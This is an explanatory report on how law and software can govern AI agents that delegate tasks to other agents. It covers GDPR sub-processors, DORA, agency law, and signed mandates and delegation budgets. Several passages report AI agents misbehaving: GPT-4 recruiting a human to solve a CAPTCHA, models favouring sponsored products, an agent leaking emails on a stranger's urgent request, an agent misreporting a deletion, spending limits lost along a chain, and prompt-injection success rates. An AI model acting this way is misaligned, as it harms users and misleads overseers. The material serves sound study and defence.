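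The controller makes the final decision to use a sub-processor and remains responsible for it. This fits awkwardly with general permission, under which a controller can approve a sub-processor by not objecting, even if it never opened the email about it. The FCC could also approve the telephone charge by silence, but a controller must be able to show that it was satisfied with the guarantees, and silence does not prove that it checked the sub-processor. In this respect the opinion is closer to *Learoyd*, where a valuer's bare conclusion did not protect the trustees.

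The law firm HSF Kramer's *EDPB Opinion How far down the supply chain do controller duties extend* calls these expectations relatively high. They are hard to meet for a shop with ten employees that buys a standard service from a very large company. The shop can object to a new sub-processor, but Article 28 does not say what happens next. If the provider will not change its plans for one customer, the shop may have to accept the sub-processor or move its records elsewhere.

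### An AI agent that finds its own helper

Suppose a furniture shop in Lyon pays an AI company to handle complaints, and a customer writes that her wardrobe arrived cracked. The company's AI agent decides to get a repair estimate from another AI agent, which assesses damage from photographs and is run by a second company that nobody at the shop has heard of. The first agent sends photographs of the wardrobe with the customer's name, address and order history, and receives an estimate four seconds later.

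The two AI agents have no legal role of their own here. Spain's data protection regulator, the AEPD, published a guide called *Agentic Artificial Intelligence* in February 2026. According to Inside Privacy's *Spanish supervisory authority issues detailed guidance on agentic AI and GDPR compliance*, the guide treats an AI agent as a technical means and attributes its processing to the organisation that deploys it. The guide itself classifies an outside service that receives personal information as part of the controller's processing as a processor. The AI company has therefore engaged the second company as a sub-processor, even though none of its employees made that choice.

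If the shop gave only specific permissions, the AI company needed one that named the second company. It should have asked for that permission and treated silence as a refusal. If the shop gave a general permission, the AI company still had to tell the shop about the addition and give it time to object. With a notice period of 30 days, the AI agent would have to wait that long before sending the photographs.

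The AI company also needed a contract that bound the second company to the duties the AI company owed the shop. The AI agent might have accepted the second company's standard terms, but those would match the shop's contract only by chance. The AEPD warns that an AI agent could enter into contracts on a user's behalf by mistake or because of an attack. It also notes that online providers often change their terms unilaterally, so a contract that was suitable when accepted may later become unsuitable.

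Advance notice works when a provider changes suppliers only occasionally and plans each change. A software company that is moving to a new cloud host can easily tell its customers a month ahead. An AI agent may find out that it needs help only after it has started a task, and may choose a different helper for the next complaint. If it handles 500 complaints a day, the shop could receive dozens of notices in a morning and would probably stop reading them.

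Under Article 28, even if the AI company had the shop's broad advance permission to use "any good damage assessor", it would still have to tell the shop which one it intended to add. In *De Bussche v Alt*, by contrast, permission to appoint "some good agent" was enough.

The AI company could instead obtain approval for several damage assessors before any complaint arrives and let its AI agent choose among them. The AEPD recommends this kind of approved list, with further limits on the services available for each type of work. It also advises against passing privileges from one AI agent to another except in authorised, predefined flows. The shop would keep control of who receives its data, but the AI agent could not use a better or cheaper assessor that was not on the list. The approved assessors would also have to report their own sub-processors, which may be difficult if their AI agents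 also look for sub-processors.

Another option is for the AI company to remove identifying details before its AI agent sends anything. The second company needs to see the crack, but not the customer's name or address. According to the AEPD, an outside service has no data protection role if it receives no personal information and cannot link the request to a user. This would work for a photograph of a wardrobe, but not for a task such as checking a customer's credit history.

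The result also depends on who runs the helper. If the AI agent had passed the photographs to an AI subagent on the AI company's own servers, no other organisation would have received them, and Article 28 would have required no new permission. A task could pass through 20 AI subagents inside one company without notice to the shop. Article 28 controls which organisations receive the data, but does little about instructions that change from one AI subagent to the next.

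If the second company also kept the photographs to train its own model, it would be using them for its own purposes and would be a controller for that use. Permission to engage a sub-processor would not cover this, and the disclosure would need its own legal ground. Freshfields' *Autonomous AI agents and the GDPR* notes that the Spanish guide expects controllers to examine the data flows and work out the role of each outside service. That is difficult to do before the AI agent has chosen the service.

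Britain's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has been more tentative. Its January 2026 report on AI agents lists, among the new risks, the difficulty of telling controllers from processors along the supply chain. Inside Privacy's *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection* notes that the report is expressly not guidance. Organisations remain responsible for the AI agents they develop, deploy or build into their systems, and Lewis Silkin's *ICO tech futures report agentic AI* (2026) summarises the ICO's position that an AI system's ability to act by itself does not remove this responsibility. That position leaves open how an AI company should give notice of a sub-processor that its agent chose seconds earlier.

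### Banks and their technology suppliers

The EU applies a similar method to banks, insurers and other financial firms under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/532* (2025), in force since July 2025, sets the detailed rules on subcontracting. They cover technology services that support a critical or important function, such as a bank's payment system, whether or not the services involve personal data.

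Before signing a contract, the bank must decide whether the provider may subcontract such a service. It must first assess whether the provider can choose and monitor subcontractors, and whether the bank itself has the skill and money to monitor the risks. It must also consider the length and complexity of the chain, and what would happen if a subcontractor failed.

| | GDPR, specific permission | GDPR, general permission | DORA, critical services |
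|---|---|---|---|
| What the customer approves at the start | Named sub-processors for stated work and a stated period | An initial list that may change | Which services the provider may subcontract, and on what conditions |
| What the provider does before a change | Asks and waits for approval | Gives notice and time to object | Gives notice of any material change and waits for approval or the end of the notice period |
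| If the customer does not answer | The provider may not make the change | The provider may make the change | The provider may make the change |

An objection has more force under the banking rules than under Article 28. A bank can reserve the right to end the contract if the provider makes a material change despite the bank's objection, makes one without approval before the notice period ends, or subcontracts a critical service that the contract did not expressly allow it to subcontract. The threat of ending the contract is weaker if the bank would need two years to move its payment system, which may be why the bank must also consider how dependent it is on a few suppliers.

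The subcontractor must also give the bank and its regulators the same rights of access, inspection and audit as the provider does, even though the bank has no direct dealings with it. The provider is responsible for what its subcontractors supply, but the bank keeps the final responsibility for obeying the law, even if it relied on the provider's assessment of the subcontractors. Trustees in England, by contrast, are liable for an agent only if they were careless.

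An AI agent that chose a new supplier for part of a payment system during a task would break DORA's rules if the choice was a material change, because the notice period could not have passed. The rules would not apply if a bank used the same agent to translate a press release, since that is not a critical function. DORA is therefore a better model than Article 28 for separating serious delegations from trivial ones, although someone still has to decide in advance which functions are critical.

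### Do regulators enforce the rules?

Regulators impose fines under Article 28. In June 2025 Germany's federal data protection commissioner fined Vodafone €15 million for failing to check and monitor partner agencies that arranged contracts for it. Employees of some agencies had invented contracts or changed real ones at customers' expense. The fine is weaker evidence of enforcement further down a chain, because Vodafone had engaged these agencies itself.

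Regulators have examined longer chains in at least one area, public bodies' use of cloud services. In January 2023 the EDPB published the results of a joint investigation, which identified eight problems. Yet in 2024, six years after the GDPR took effect, the Danish regulator thought the extent of some of a controller's duties was unclear. Unlike the ban on unauthorised sub-processors, which was clear throughout, the duty to know and check companies three or four steps away was unclear, so a regulator would have found it harder to justify a large fine for breaching it.

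The use of unapproved sub-processors is also hard to detect. A controller cannot complain about a sub-processor it doesn't know about, and the processor that broke the rule has little reason to mention it. The breach may come to light only when the sub-processor loses the data or a customer asks who has it. AI agents could make detection easier if their operators keep good records. The AEPD recommends logging the sources and services an agent uses, and a regulator could compare such a log with the list of approved sub-processors. In the furniture shop's case, the log would show the second company's name and when it received the photographs.

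## Could agency law's rule apply to AI agents?

Data protection law restricts an AI agent's choice of helper only when personal data goes to another organisation. Agency law's rule against sub-delegation is broader, because it covers any task that calls for judgment. But the rule applies to agents in the legal sense, and American law does not count software as an agent.

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) quotes the Restatement's comment that computer programs are "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". Under the Restatement, an agent must be a person, meaning a human being, an organisation, a government body or another entity that can hold rights and owe obligations. An AI agent that books a flight therefore has the same legal status as a telephone used to book one. Only an agent can appoint a subagent, so AI subagents are not subagents in law either, and a user whose task passes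 through twenty of them has used a complicated tool.

The comment dates from 2006 and describes the law "at present", which Kolt reads as leaving room for change. Legal scholars disagree about whether to change it. Matthew Scherer argues that agency law already accounts for agents using discretion and sometimes departing from their instructions, as AI agents do. Anthony Bellia argued the opposite in 2001, saying that a relationship between a user and a bot with actual authority would be unrecognisable as one between principal and agent. Samir Chopra and Laurence White suggest that the case for applying agency law grows with the system's autonomy.

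Simon Chesterman raises a good objection to that scale. A principal is generally not liable for what an agent does beyond the agent's actual or apparent authority. If the agent is human, the injured person can then sue the agent. If the agent is software, the user could escape liability when the system has gone furthest out of control, and the injured person would have nobody else in the relationship to sue.

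### Treating the program's act as the user's

Contract law avoids the problem by attributing what a program does to the person who uses it. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute that nearly every American state has adopted, calls a program that acts without human review an "electronic agent" but treats it as a tool. Under section 14, two such programs can form a contract between their users even if no individual knew what they were doing or read the terms. According to the official comment, the necessary intention comes from the programming and use of the machine. The majority in *Pintarich*, by contrast, looked for a mental process in the tax officer who dealt with the request, and found none.

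The UNCITRAL Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the United Nations' trade law commission adopted in 2024, takes a similar approach, though it binds nobody until a country enacts it. Unless the parties have agreed on another procedure, it attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. However, the other party cannot rely on an action that it knew, or should have known, the user could not reasonably have expected. For example, a seller who receives an order for 4,000 office chairs from a firm with six employees would have reason to check.

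These laws determine who is party to a contract, which is mostly what a seller needs to know. They do not cover which tasks an AI agent may pass on, or what the user can claim if it passes on one it should not have. The agency rules are at least a useful model for those questions. Kolt uses them to analyse AI agents and does not claim that they apply directly.

### When should an AI agent be able to appoint a helper?

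Kolt starts with the example of a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction does not mention helpers, but the agent might start copies of itself, use another company's AI agent or hire people. Kolt notes that researchers used the language model GPT-4 to recruit a crowd worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out.

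Kolt asks when an AI agent should have authority to appoint an AI subagent, and whether it should be able to appoint a human one. He also asks whether an AI subagent should report only to the AI agent that created it or also to the human user, and whose interests should come first if the two conflict. Reporting matters because the user usually knows much less about the AI subagent than the AI agent does. In *De Bussche v Alt*, the owner learned of the purchase by Alt, the substitute agent, only after it had happened, although the intermediary firm had known that Alt was thinking of buying.

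Kolt finds some guidance in the two exceptions from *De Bussche v Alt*: the principal's consent, and an emergency in which the agent cannot reach her. The Restatement bases consent on what the agent reasonably believes, but Kolt notes that it is hard and controversial to say what an AI agent believes.

A court could avoid that difficulty by asking what a reasonable person would have understood from the user's instructions and settings. A user who had turned on delegation would then have consented to some helpers, but perhaps not to giving an unknown helper access to her bank account.

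The emergency exception should rarely apply. An AI agent can message its user at any hour, so contact is seldom impossible, even if the reply is slow. Losing a cheap hotel rate because the user is asleep is hardly an emergency. The exception fits better where software must act within seconds to prevent a loss, for instance by paying another service to restore a failing website.

### Nothing to lose

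Agency law also relies on incentives, monitoring and enforcement to keep agents within their authority, and Kolt doubts that these will work on software. Alt had to give up a profit of $70,000, which would deter other agents. An AI agent has no money or career to lose. Kolt quotes Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey as saying that robots "will maximize whatever they are programmed to maximize". Developers could program an AI agent to protect its own funds, but the philosopher Matthew Oliver points out that this would create the conflict of interest that agency law tries to prevent.

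Incentives may also address the wrong problem. They can discourage a disloyal broker from knowingly disregarding what his client wants, but according to Kolt, AI agents more often fail because they lack the competence for an unfamiliar task, which a bonus does not fix.

Monitoring is difficult because AI agents work very fast and may take actions that nobody thought to check for. A second AI system can monitor the first, but it may have the same weaknesses. Kolt accepts that software has one advantage over people, since developers can make it record everything it does. How much these records help depends on the limit being checked. A program can easily compare a price with a budget but will struggle to judge whether a hotel suits the guests, much as an inexperienced trustee would struggle to judge a fund manager's decisions.

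As for enforcement, a user can dismiss an AI agent by switching it off, but that may be costly if her business depends on the agent. It may also not be enough. Kolt cites work by Alan Chan and colleagues, who warn that stopping an agent from doing further harm may mean stopping its subagents too.

The law therefore cannot discipline the software, but it can still discipline the companies that build and run it, which have money and reputations to lose. Kolt's proposals on liability are aimed at these companies.

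### Several parties steer one AI agent

It can be hard to tell which company to discipline. Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, point out that agency law treats even a long chain of people as a series of pairs, each with one principal and one agent. An AI agent, however, has several controllers at once. One company trains the model, another may run it on its servers, and a third writes the standing instructions and connects the tools. The user, who then types a request, usually has no contract with most of these companies and cannot see what they told the system to do.

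This makes loyalty difficult. Cheong and colleagues cite tests by Wu and colleagues (2026) of 23 language models, most of which recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents. This resembles Alt's secret profit, except that the company behind the model collects the money.

Outsiders can also take control of an AI agent, because it reads its user's instructions and a stranger's web page as text in the same stream and may obey either. In tests by Shapira and colleagues (2026), an AI agent disclosed 124 emails, including bank details and medical records, after someone other than its owner said the request was urgent. In another test, someone gained administrator access by using a false display name. In a delegation chain, an AI subagent may be unable to tell whether an instruction came from the user, the AI agent above it or an advertisement.

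The user also cannot rely on the AI agent's reports. One AI agent that Shapira and colleagues tested said it had deleted certain names, but it had removed them only from a memory file and still held them in the current session. Cheong and colleagues cite a finding that the computing cost of the same coding task can vary up to thirtyfold between runs, so an AI agent may not be able to tell its user in advance what a job will cost.

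They conclude that AI agents cannot meet an agent's duties of loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience. But an agent who fails in these duties is still an agent, so this shows only that AI agents would make bad ones. Alt was disloyal, and the court held him to his duties because he was an agent. The argument about accountability is stronger, because a duty means little if whoever owes it cannot pay for a breach or care about having to pay.

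Some scholars would make the provider liable for its AI agent as an employer is liable for an employee. Cheong and colleagues think the existing test fits AI badly, because courts decide whether an employee was acting within the scope of the job partly by looking for personal motives, and software has none. They would keep the idea behind employer liability, that whoever can best manage the risk should be liable, and they suggest that a statute could give each company in the supply chain its own duties.

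### Accept the liability, or stop and ask

In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Google DeepMind researchers Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) propose a way to assign responsibility when AI agents delegate tasks along a long chain. They imagine a person whose AI assistant passes a task to a second AI agent, which passes part of it to a third, and so on. Nobody can reasonably expect the person to inspect the fifth or sixth agent. In their basic scheme, each agent is responsible to the one before it for everything it took on, including any part it passed on. If the third agent's work causes a loss, the first claims against the second, and the second claims against the third.

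A claim that has to climb a long chain can fail at any link. They therefore suggest "liability firebreaks", points fixed in advance at which an AI agent must do one of two things:

1. It accepts full liability for everything that happens further down the chain, in effect insuring the user against the failures of later AI agents.
2. It stops and asks the human principal for fresh authority.

Both options have parallels in existing law. The first resembles an agent's responsibility for a subagent, or a processor's for its sub-processor, and the second is the old rule against sub-delegation. The firebreak adds a choice between them, so an agent can pass a task on without new consent as long as somebody has guaranteed the result. Tomašev and colleagues want stricter firebreaks for steps that are hard to undo, such as a financial trade, than for drafting an email.

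The first option is difficult because software owns nothing. Tomašev and colleagues propose that whoever takes on a task should deposit a stake before starting. The delegator can challenge the work within a fixed period by depositing a matching sum, and if software cannot resolve the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides who gets the money. But an AI agent can only deposit money that a person or company has provided. When an AI agent "accepts full liability", a company is giving a guarantee through its software, which is worth only as much as the company can pay.

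Full liability for everything downstream also has no upper limit, and a $500 deposit does not cover a $15,000 mistake. A company would probably buy insurance, charge more, or, as Barclays did with the Calico Printers' Association, cap its liability in the small print. Tomašev and colleagues worry that safety could become a "luxury good" if reliable delegation costs more, and say every user should get a minimum level of protection.

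The second option costs the company almost nothing, and it shifts responsibility to the user, who has now approved the next step. A company that is free to choose may therefore program its AI agent to ask about everything. Tomašev and colleagues recognise that people who receive too many requests start approving them without reading. They also warn against a "moral crumple zone", a person who has no real control over a system and is there mainly to take the blame. They would interrupt the user only for important or uncertain steps. A firebreak therefore needs a rule about which steps justify a question, and the company should not write that rule alone, because it saves money by asking.

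### A $35,000 booking

Suppose an accounting firm in Ohio lets its AI agent spend up to $20,000 on a client conference. The agent engages an events company's AI agent to find a venue. The events company's agent then engages a booking company's AI agent, which signs a $35,000 contract with a hotel in the accounting firm's name, without any human having read the agents' messages.

The first transfer is not sub-delegation in law, although it looks like it. The firm's AI agent is the firm's tool, so the firm itself has engaged the events company. The events company is a legal person and can be an agent. When its software brings in the booking company, the events company is handing on part of its job as an agent, and the rule applies for the first time.

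The events company therefore needed the firm's consent to use the booking company. A court might infer consent if events companies normally book hotels through such services and the firm had reason to know this. The inference would be weaker if the firm had chosen the events company for its own knowledge of local hotels.

The firm's consent to the use of a subagent would not authorize the price, because an agent with authority to spend $20,000 cannot give a subagent authority to spend $35,000. Whether the hotel can hold the firm to the contract therefore depends largely on at which step the spending limit was lost.

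| What happened to the $20,000 limit | Is the firm bound to the hotel? | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| The firm's AI agent never mentioned it | Probably, if $35,000 was a reasonable price for what the message asked for | The firm, unless its software supplier has agreed to cover such errors |
| The events company's AI agent received it but did not pass it on | Only if the firm's own conduct made the authority look real | The events company |
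| The booking company's AI agent received it and ignored it | Only if the firm's own conduct made the authority look real | The booking company, or the events company if the booking company cannot pay |

The case in the first row is the most dangerous for users because the AI agent's message counts as the firm's own. If the message asked for a venue for 120 people and gave no price, the events company could reasonably believe that the firm would pay the going rate, and that belief would give it actual authority to book at that rate. A limit that the firm gave only to its own software would not reduce this authority, because the events company didn't know about it.

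In the other two cases the firm told the events company about the limit, so the contract went beyond what the firm had authorised. Apparent authority could still bind the firm, for instance if the firm had told the hotel that the events company was handling everything. Otherwise the firm can refuse the contract or ratify it. If it ratifies, it must accept the whole booking at $35,000, and it may lose its claim against the events company for exceeding the limit.

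If the firm refuses, the hotel can claim against the booking company for breach of warranty of authority, even if the booking company's software followed the message it received exactly. The booking company would then have to recover its loss from the events company, which left out the limit. If the firm is bound and has to pay, it would claim against the events company, which is responsible for its subagent.

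The laws on automated contracts give the hotel only limited help. Section 14 would allow the booking company's program and the hotel's program to make a contract without human review. But the program that signed belonged to the booking company, so the hotel still needs ordinary agency law to hold the accounting firm to the contract. If the booking request had stated a budget of $20,000, the hotel would have a further problem under the UNCITRAL Model Law, because it should then have realised that the firm did not expect a bill for $35,000.

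A firebreak could have prevented the dispute by requiring the booking company's AI agent to stop when the price passed $20,000 and ask the firm's office manager, who could have answered in a minute. Asking is plainly better here than having the agent accept liability, because a short question is little trouble when so much money is involved. But that agent, the third in the chain, could have stopped at $20,000 only if it had been given that limit.

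The example could also involve disloyalty. The events company's AI agent may have favoured this hotel because the hotel pays the company a commission. If the firm did not know and consent, the events company would have to hand over the commission, as Alt handed over his profit, but the firm would first have to find out about it.

### Workday and the rejected applicant

No court appears to have decided a case quite like the conference booking, but an American court has considered a claim against a company whose software makes decisions for its customers. Workday sells a platform that employers use to screen job applicants. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs through it. According to *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026), he was rejected every time, often within minutes and often before anyone at the employer had opened his file. In February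 2023 he sued Workday, but not the employers, for discrimination.

The discrimination statutes Mobley relied on count an employer's agent as an employer, and in July 2024 a federal court in California allowed his claim to proceed on that basis. Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that the court rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But the court accepted that Workday could plausibly be an agent, because its customers had delegated to it their traditional function of rejecting candidates or moving them forward. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) notes that the court partly wanted to avoid a loophole in liability, and that the federal agency that enforces these laws had supported Mobley's theory.

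The agent in this theory is Workday, a company with money, and its software remains a tool. The ruling is therefore consistent with the Restatement, and someone can still be held responsible for the decision. The court did not ask whether the employers were allowed to delegate. In *Barnard*, the suspension was void because the board had passed on its power, whereas here the delegation gives the applicant another party to sue.

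The ruling established only that Mobley's allegations, if true, could make Workday an agent. He must still prove them and prove discrimination. In May 2025 the court gave preliminary approval for him to represent applicants aged 40 or over who choose to join the age claim. According to HR Dive, Workday argued in January 2026 that the age discrimination statute does not protect job applicants from neutral practices that harm older people more. Mobley filed a third amended complaint on 27 March 2026. His request to represent a wider class was still pending when Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit* appeared.

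### A shopper's permission and Amazon's refusal

A user may authorise an AI agent to deal with a business that refuses to deal with AI agents. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over such a case in November 2025. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an assistant that can use a shopper's Amazon account to find and buy products. Amazon said the assistant broke its terms of service and did not identify itself as an AI agent.

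On 9 March 2026 a federal court in California ordered Perplexity to stop while the case continued. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the judge thought Amazon would probably win because it had not authorised the access, and that the users' permission made no difference. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, put the order on hold later that month and set it aside on 4 August.

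The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits unauthorised access to computers. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), the appeals court held that on these facts the user, not the AI tool, "accesses" Amazon's website within the meaning of the Act. Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026) report that Amazon was also unlikely to succeed under a similar California statute.

This applies the Restatement's view of software to a new setting. The assistant is the shopper's instrument, so her right to use her own account covers the assistant's use of it. That conclusion is not obvious, because Perplexity did much of the work. The opinion, quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), describes how the assistant takes screenshots of the page, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to go next. The court could instead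 have said that Perplexity was using the shopper's account with her permission, which is closer to how the court in Mobley's case described Workday.

A user's permission was therefore enough under these two statutes, for now. According to Mealey's *9th Circuit Vacates Injunction In Amazon Suit Against Perplexity* (2026), the judges stressed the limits of their decision. It concerned a temporary order, and the judges did not decide whether a shopper who uses the assistant breaks her own contract with Amazon. Amazon said it disagreed and was considering its next steps. The case itself remains open, according to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*.

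The court relied on the fact that the assistant depends on the user's direction. That reasoning would be harder to apply if the assistant passed the shopping to another company's AI agent, unknown to the shopper, because it would be much harder to say that she was the one visiting Amazon. Her permission to the assistant might not extend to that second agent, just as a principal's consent to one substitute does not automatically cover the next.

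### Duties for users, deployers and developers

If software cannot owe duties, the law has to divide them among the people and companies involved. Kolt suggests considering who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to remedy it. He prefers this to considering only who was at fault, because each company could blame the AI agent's autonomy.

A user can limit what the AI agent may spend, decide whether it may involve others, and respond to its prompts. Those are reasonable duties for the accounting firm, which also has to accept the contracts its own software makes. A consumer's duties should be lighter, because a consumer may have no way of knowing that a second company is involved.

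The deployer, the company that offers an AI agent as a service, knows more. In the conference example, both the events company and the booking company were deployers. A deployer can check another service before its AI agent uses it, and make sure every limit it receives reaches the next company. It should be responsible for the helpers it brings in, as an agent is for a subagent. Under the Restatement, a principal is also liable for negligence in choosing, training or supervising an agent, and Kolt thinks a similar rule could cover the companies that design, deploy and supervise AI agents.

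Developers are less involved in individual bookings, and a company that trains a general model may never learn that the model was used to book a hotel. But if a model regularly leaves out spending limits when it writes instructions for an AI subagent, the developer is the one who can find the fault in testing and correct it for everyone. The developer should also warn deployers about faults it has not corrected.

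These duties should depend on how much control a company could have exercised. Oliver warns that if liability depends on the control a company actually exercised, operators will have a reason to leave their systems unsupervised. Kolt identifies a similar problem with the standard of care. Agency law expects more of an agent with special skills, so a large developer might avoid building specialised AI agents and leave them to smaller companies that build them less safely.

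Liability for negligence usually covers only foreseeable harm, and Kolt doubts that this restriction suits systems whose behaviour is so hard to predict. It would not have hurt the accounting firm's claim, since anyone who connects three AI agents can foresee that a budget may get lost between them. The firm would have more trouble proving what happened, because the messages are on other companies' servers. Cheong and colleagues suggest shifting the burden of proof when the defendant controls the evidence. If the events company could not produce the message its AI agent sent to the booking company, a court would then presume that the message had left out the $20,000 limit.

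## Limits built into software: signed mandates and delegation budgets

The accounting firm's $20,000 limit could get lost because it was only a line in a message, which any AI agent along the way could leave out. The firm can instead put the limit in a signed credential, a short file that sets out what its AI agent may do. When that AI agent hands on part of the work, it signs a second file for the AI subagent, which may only repeat or tighten the terms of the first. To pay a hotel, the AI subagent must present both files. The payment service checks each signature and compares each file with the one before it. It refuses the payment if a signature is false or if an AI agent passed on more authority than it received.

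This rule is called attenuation, and the European court applied it to the High Authority in *Meroni*. The court could act only after the High Authority had ordered Meroni to pay. A signed credential lets the service apply the rule before anyone spends money, and an AI subagent cannot change the terms it received without invalidating the signature.

A service can enforce only the limits it receives. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a user who lets an assistant send one summary to Alice. The system turns this into a credential that permits sending mail in general. The mail service could check that credential correctly and still deliver the summary to Bob.

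Where the check takes place also matters. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) says that a check close to the AI model has more information about the task but less power to stop an action. A check at the bank's end is harder to avoid, but the bank may see only a valid credential and not the request behind it.

### What OAuth records

Many online services already use OAuth, a standard that lets a person give an app limited access to an account without sharing a password. The app receives a token, which the service accepts as proof of permission. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines how a program can trade one token for another, including a token for acting on someone else's behalf.

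The new token can contain an "act" field that names whoever is acting now, with earlier actors nested inside it. In the conference example, a token might name the office manager as the user, the AI subagent as the current actor and the firm's main AI agent as an earlier one. A "may_act" field can restrict who may act for whom.

OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693) records the delegation chain but does little to control it. In *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) point out that earlier actors are "informational only" and that RFC 8693 does not define how to preserve or check the chain. If a company in the middle of the chain left out a name, the service receiving the token would have no standard way to detect the omission. In a June 2026 draft, Prasad and colleagues propose six ways of recording the chain, which differ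 in how much of it they disclose.

A complete chain would still not limit what each AI agent can do. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) notes that token exchange does not calculate a narrower permission at each step, forbid dangerous combinations of permitted actions, or account for what an AI agent has already done. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) adds that a token's contents stay fixed once a server issues it. The paper proposes treating each delegation more like a term in a contract, with conditions that the system checks at every request, such as "expires in 10 seconds".

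### MANDATO's signed mandates

Racioppi (2026), in *Mandato*, describes a system called MANDATO that puts the check in a proxy, a program between the AI agent and its tools. Every request to a tool passes through the proxy, and the tools accept connections from nothing else. The principal signs a mandate with eight fields, M = (id, P, A, Σ, Γ, V, D, σ_P). The firm's mandate might look like this:

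| Field | What it contains | Conference example |
|---|---|---|
| id | A unique identifier | Mandate 0417 |
| P | The principal, with a verifiable identity | The accounting firm |
| A | The AI agent, identified by its key, software and model version | The firm's main AI agent |
| Σ | The tools it may use, and the limits on each | Pay venues and caterers, up to $20,000 in total |
| Γ | Conditions such as time of day, and a stated purpose | Office hours, for the client conference |
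| V | The period of validity | 1 to 31 March |
| D | Whether it may issue sub-mandates, and to what depth | Yes, one step |
| σ_P | The principal's digital signature | The firm's signature |

For each tool, the principal also chooses whether to forbid it, let requests that meet the limits go ahead automatically, or have a person confirm them first. The limits are written as exact values, lists and number ranges so that the system can explain each one in a line. The proxy refuses a request if the mandate has expired, a signature fails verification or the tool is unknown. No AI model takes part in this decision, so a persuasive message cannot change it.

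A sub-mandate is valid only if its tools and limits fall within those of the original mandate, its period fits inside the original period, and it keeps every original condition, though it may add others. If the original mandate requires a person to confirm an action, a sub-mandate cannot make that action automatic. The firm's AI agent could therefore let an AI subagent pay a hotel up to $12,000 until 15 March, but it could not authorize $22,000 or let the permission run until April. The proxy checks every signature in the chain and checks that each sub-mandate stays within the mandate above it.

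Racioppi modelled the mandate on the contract of the same name in Articles 1703 to 1741 of the Italian Civil Code, under which an agent acts in the principal's name and on the principal's behalf. The document is meant to be readable by lawyers and auditors as well as engineers. Racioppi also compares the check on the whole chain, more loosely, to the Italian rules on substitutes. Those rules mainly determine who is liable for a substitute, whereas MANDATO blocks an unauthorised one and leaves liability to the courts. A contract also needs two parties, and an AI agent is not normally a legal person. Racioppi accepts that the legal reading is not "settled doctrine". A court might find it easier to treat the mandate as evidence of what the firm authorised than as a contract, and even that would help in a dispute over a budget.

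MANDATO is still under construction, and Racioppi reports a plan for testing it but no results. The two main targets are to keep the delay within 5 per cent of a tool's median running time in 95 per cent of automatic decisions, and to log every call even when parts of the system crash. Racioppi also plans to measure how often people abandon the confirmation screen and how many of an organisation's real limits the simple language can express. The last measurement may matter most, because a firm that cannot write its limits in the language will have to enforce them some other way.

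### A budget that the whole chain uses up

Muruaga takes the idea further by keeping count of what the AI agents have done. Each one has a scope S = (R, A, D, X), which covers resources, types of action, classes of data and prohibited combinations of actions. When one AI agent delegates to another, the system combines the first one's scope with the scope of the second one's role:

S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

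The AI subagent receives only the resources, actions and data that appear in both scopes, and is subject to every prohibition in either. Under one possible prohibition, an AI agent could read confidential documents or email outsiders, but not both in the same session.

The delegation budget adds six ceilings, on the depth of the chain, the cumulative effect of all actions, the number of irreversible effects, the sensitivity of the data, combinations across domains, and the cost of running the software. These ceilings can stay the same or fall along the chain, but AI agents cannot raise them.

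To measure cumulative effect, Muruaga gives each resource a score from 0 to 1 for the damage that misusing it could do. In one example, a calendar entry scores 0.14, a shared team document 0.40 and a customer's personal record 0.72. An AI agent may use a resource only if the resource's score is no higher than the unused part of the agent's ceiling.

Suppose the main AI agent has a ceiling of 1.0 and changes one calendar entry. By default the ceiling falls by 30 per cent with each delegation, so its AI subagent has a ceiling of 0.70. The AI subagent also inherits the 0.14 already used, which leaves 0.56. That is enough to edit the team document but not to open the customer record. If it edits the document and then delegates, the next AI subagent has a ceiling of 0.49 with 0.54 already used, so it can do nothing.

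Muruaga proves that an AI agent's reach can never exceed its predecessor's, provided that each agent starts from the amount of the budget its predecessor had used. But the reach need not shrink. If a company keeps the same scope and ceilings at every step, and the agents have used none of the budget, the eighth agent could do as much damage as the first.

### What the tests covered

Only 99 of the 3,154 cases in Muruaga's evaluation are dedicated to delegation chains, which range from two to eight steps. The software gave the expected answer in all 99, permitting 23 requests and refusing 76. In a separate test, it blocked an action beyond the depth ceiling. Muruaga designed both the system and the tests, so the results show that the program follows its own rules but are weaker evidence of how it would handle attacks Muruaga did not think of.

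Most of the other cases come from public collections of attacks that use hidden instructions to try to make an AI agent misuse its tools. One collection, InjecAgent, contains 544 attempts to steal data. None succeeded when the list of prohibited combinations was complete, but 39.9 per cent did after Muruaga removed a single pair. InjecAgent also contains 510 attempts to cause direct harm, and 60.4 per cent of these succeeded even with the full list, because they needed only one action, which the AI agent had permission to take.

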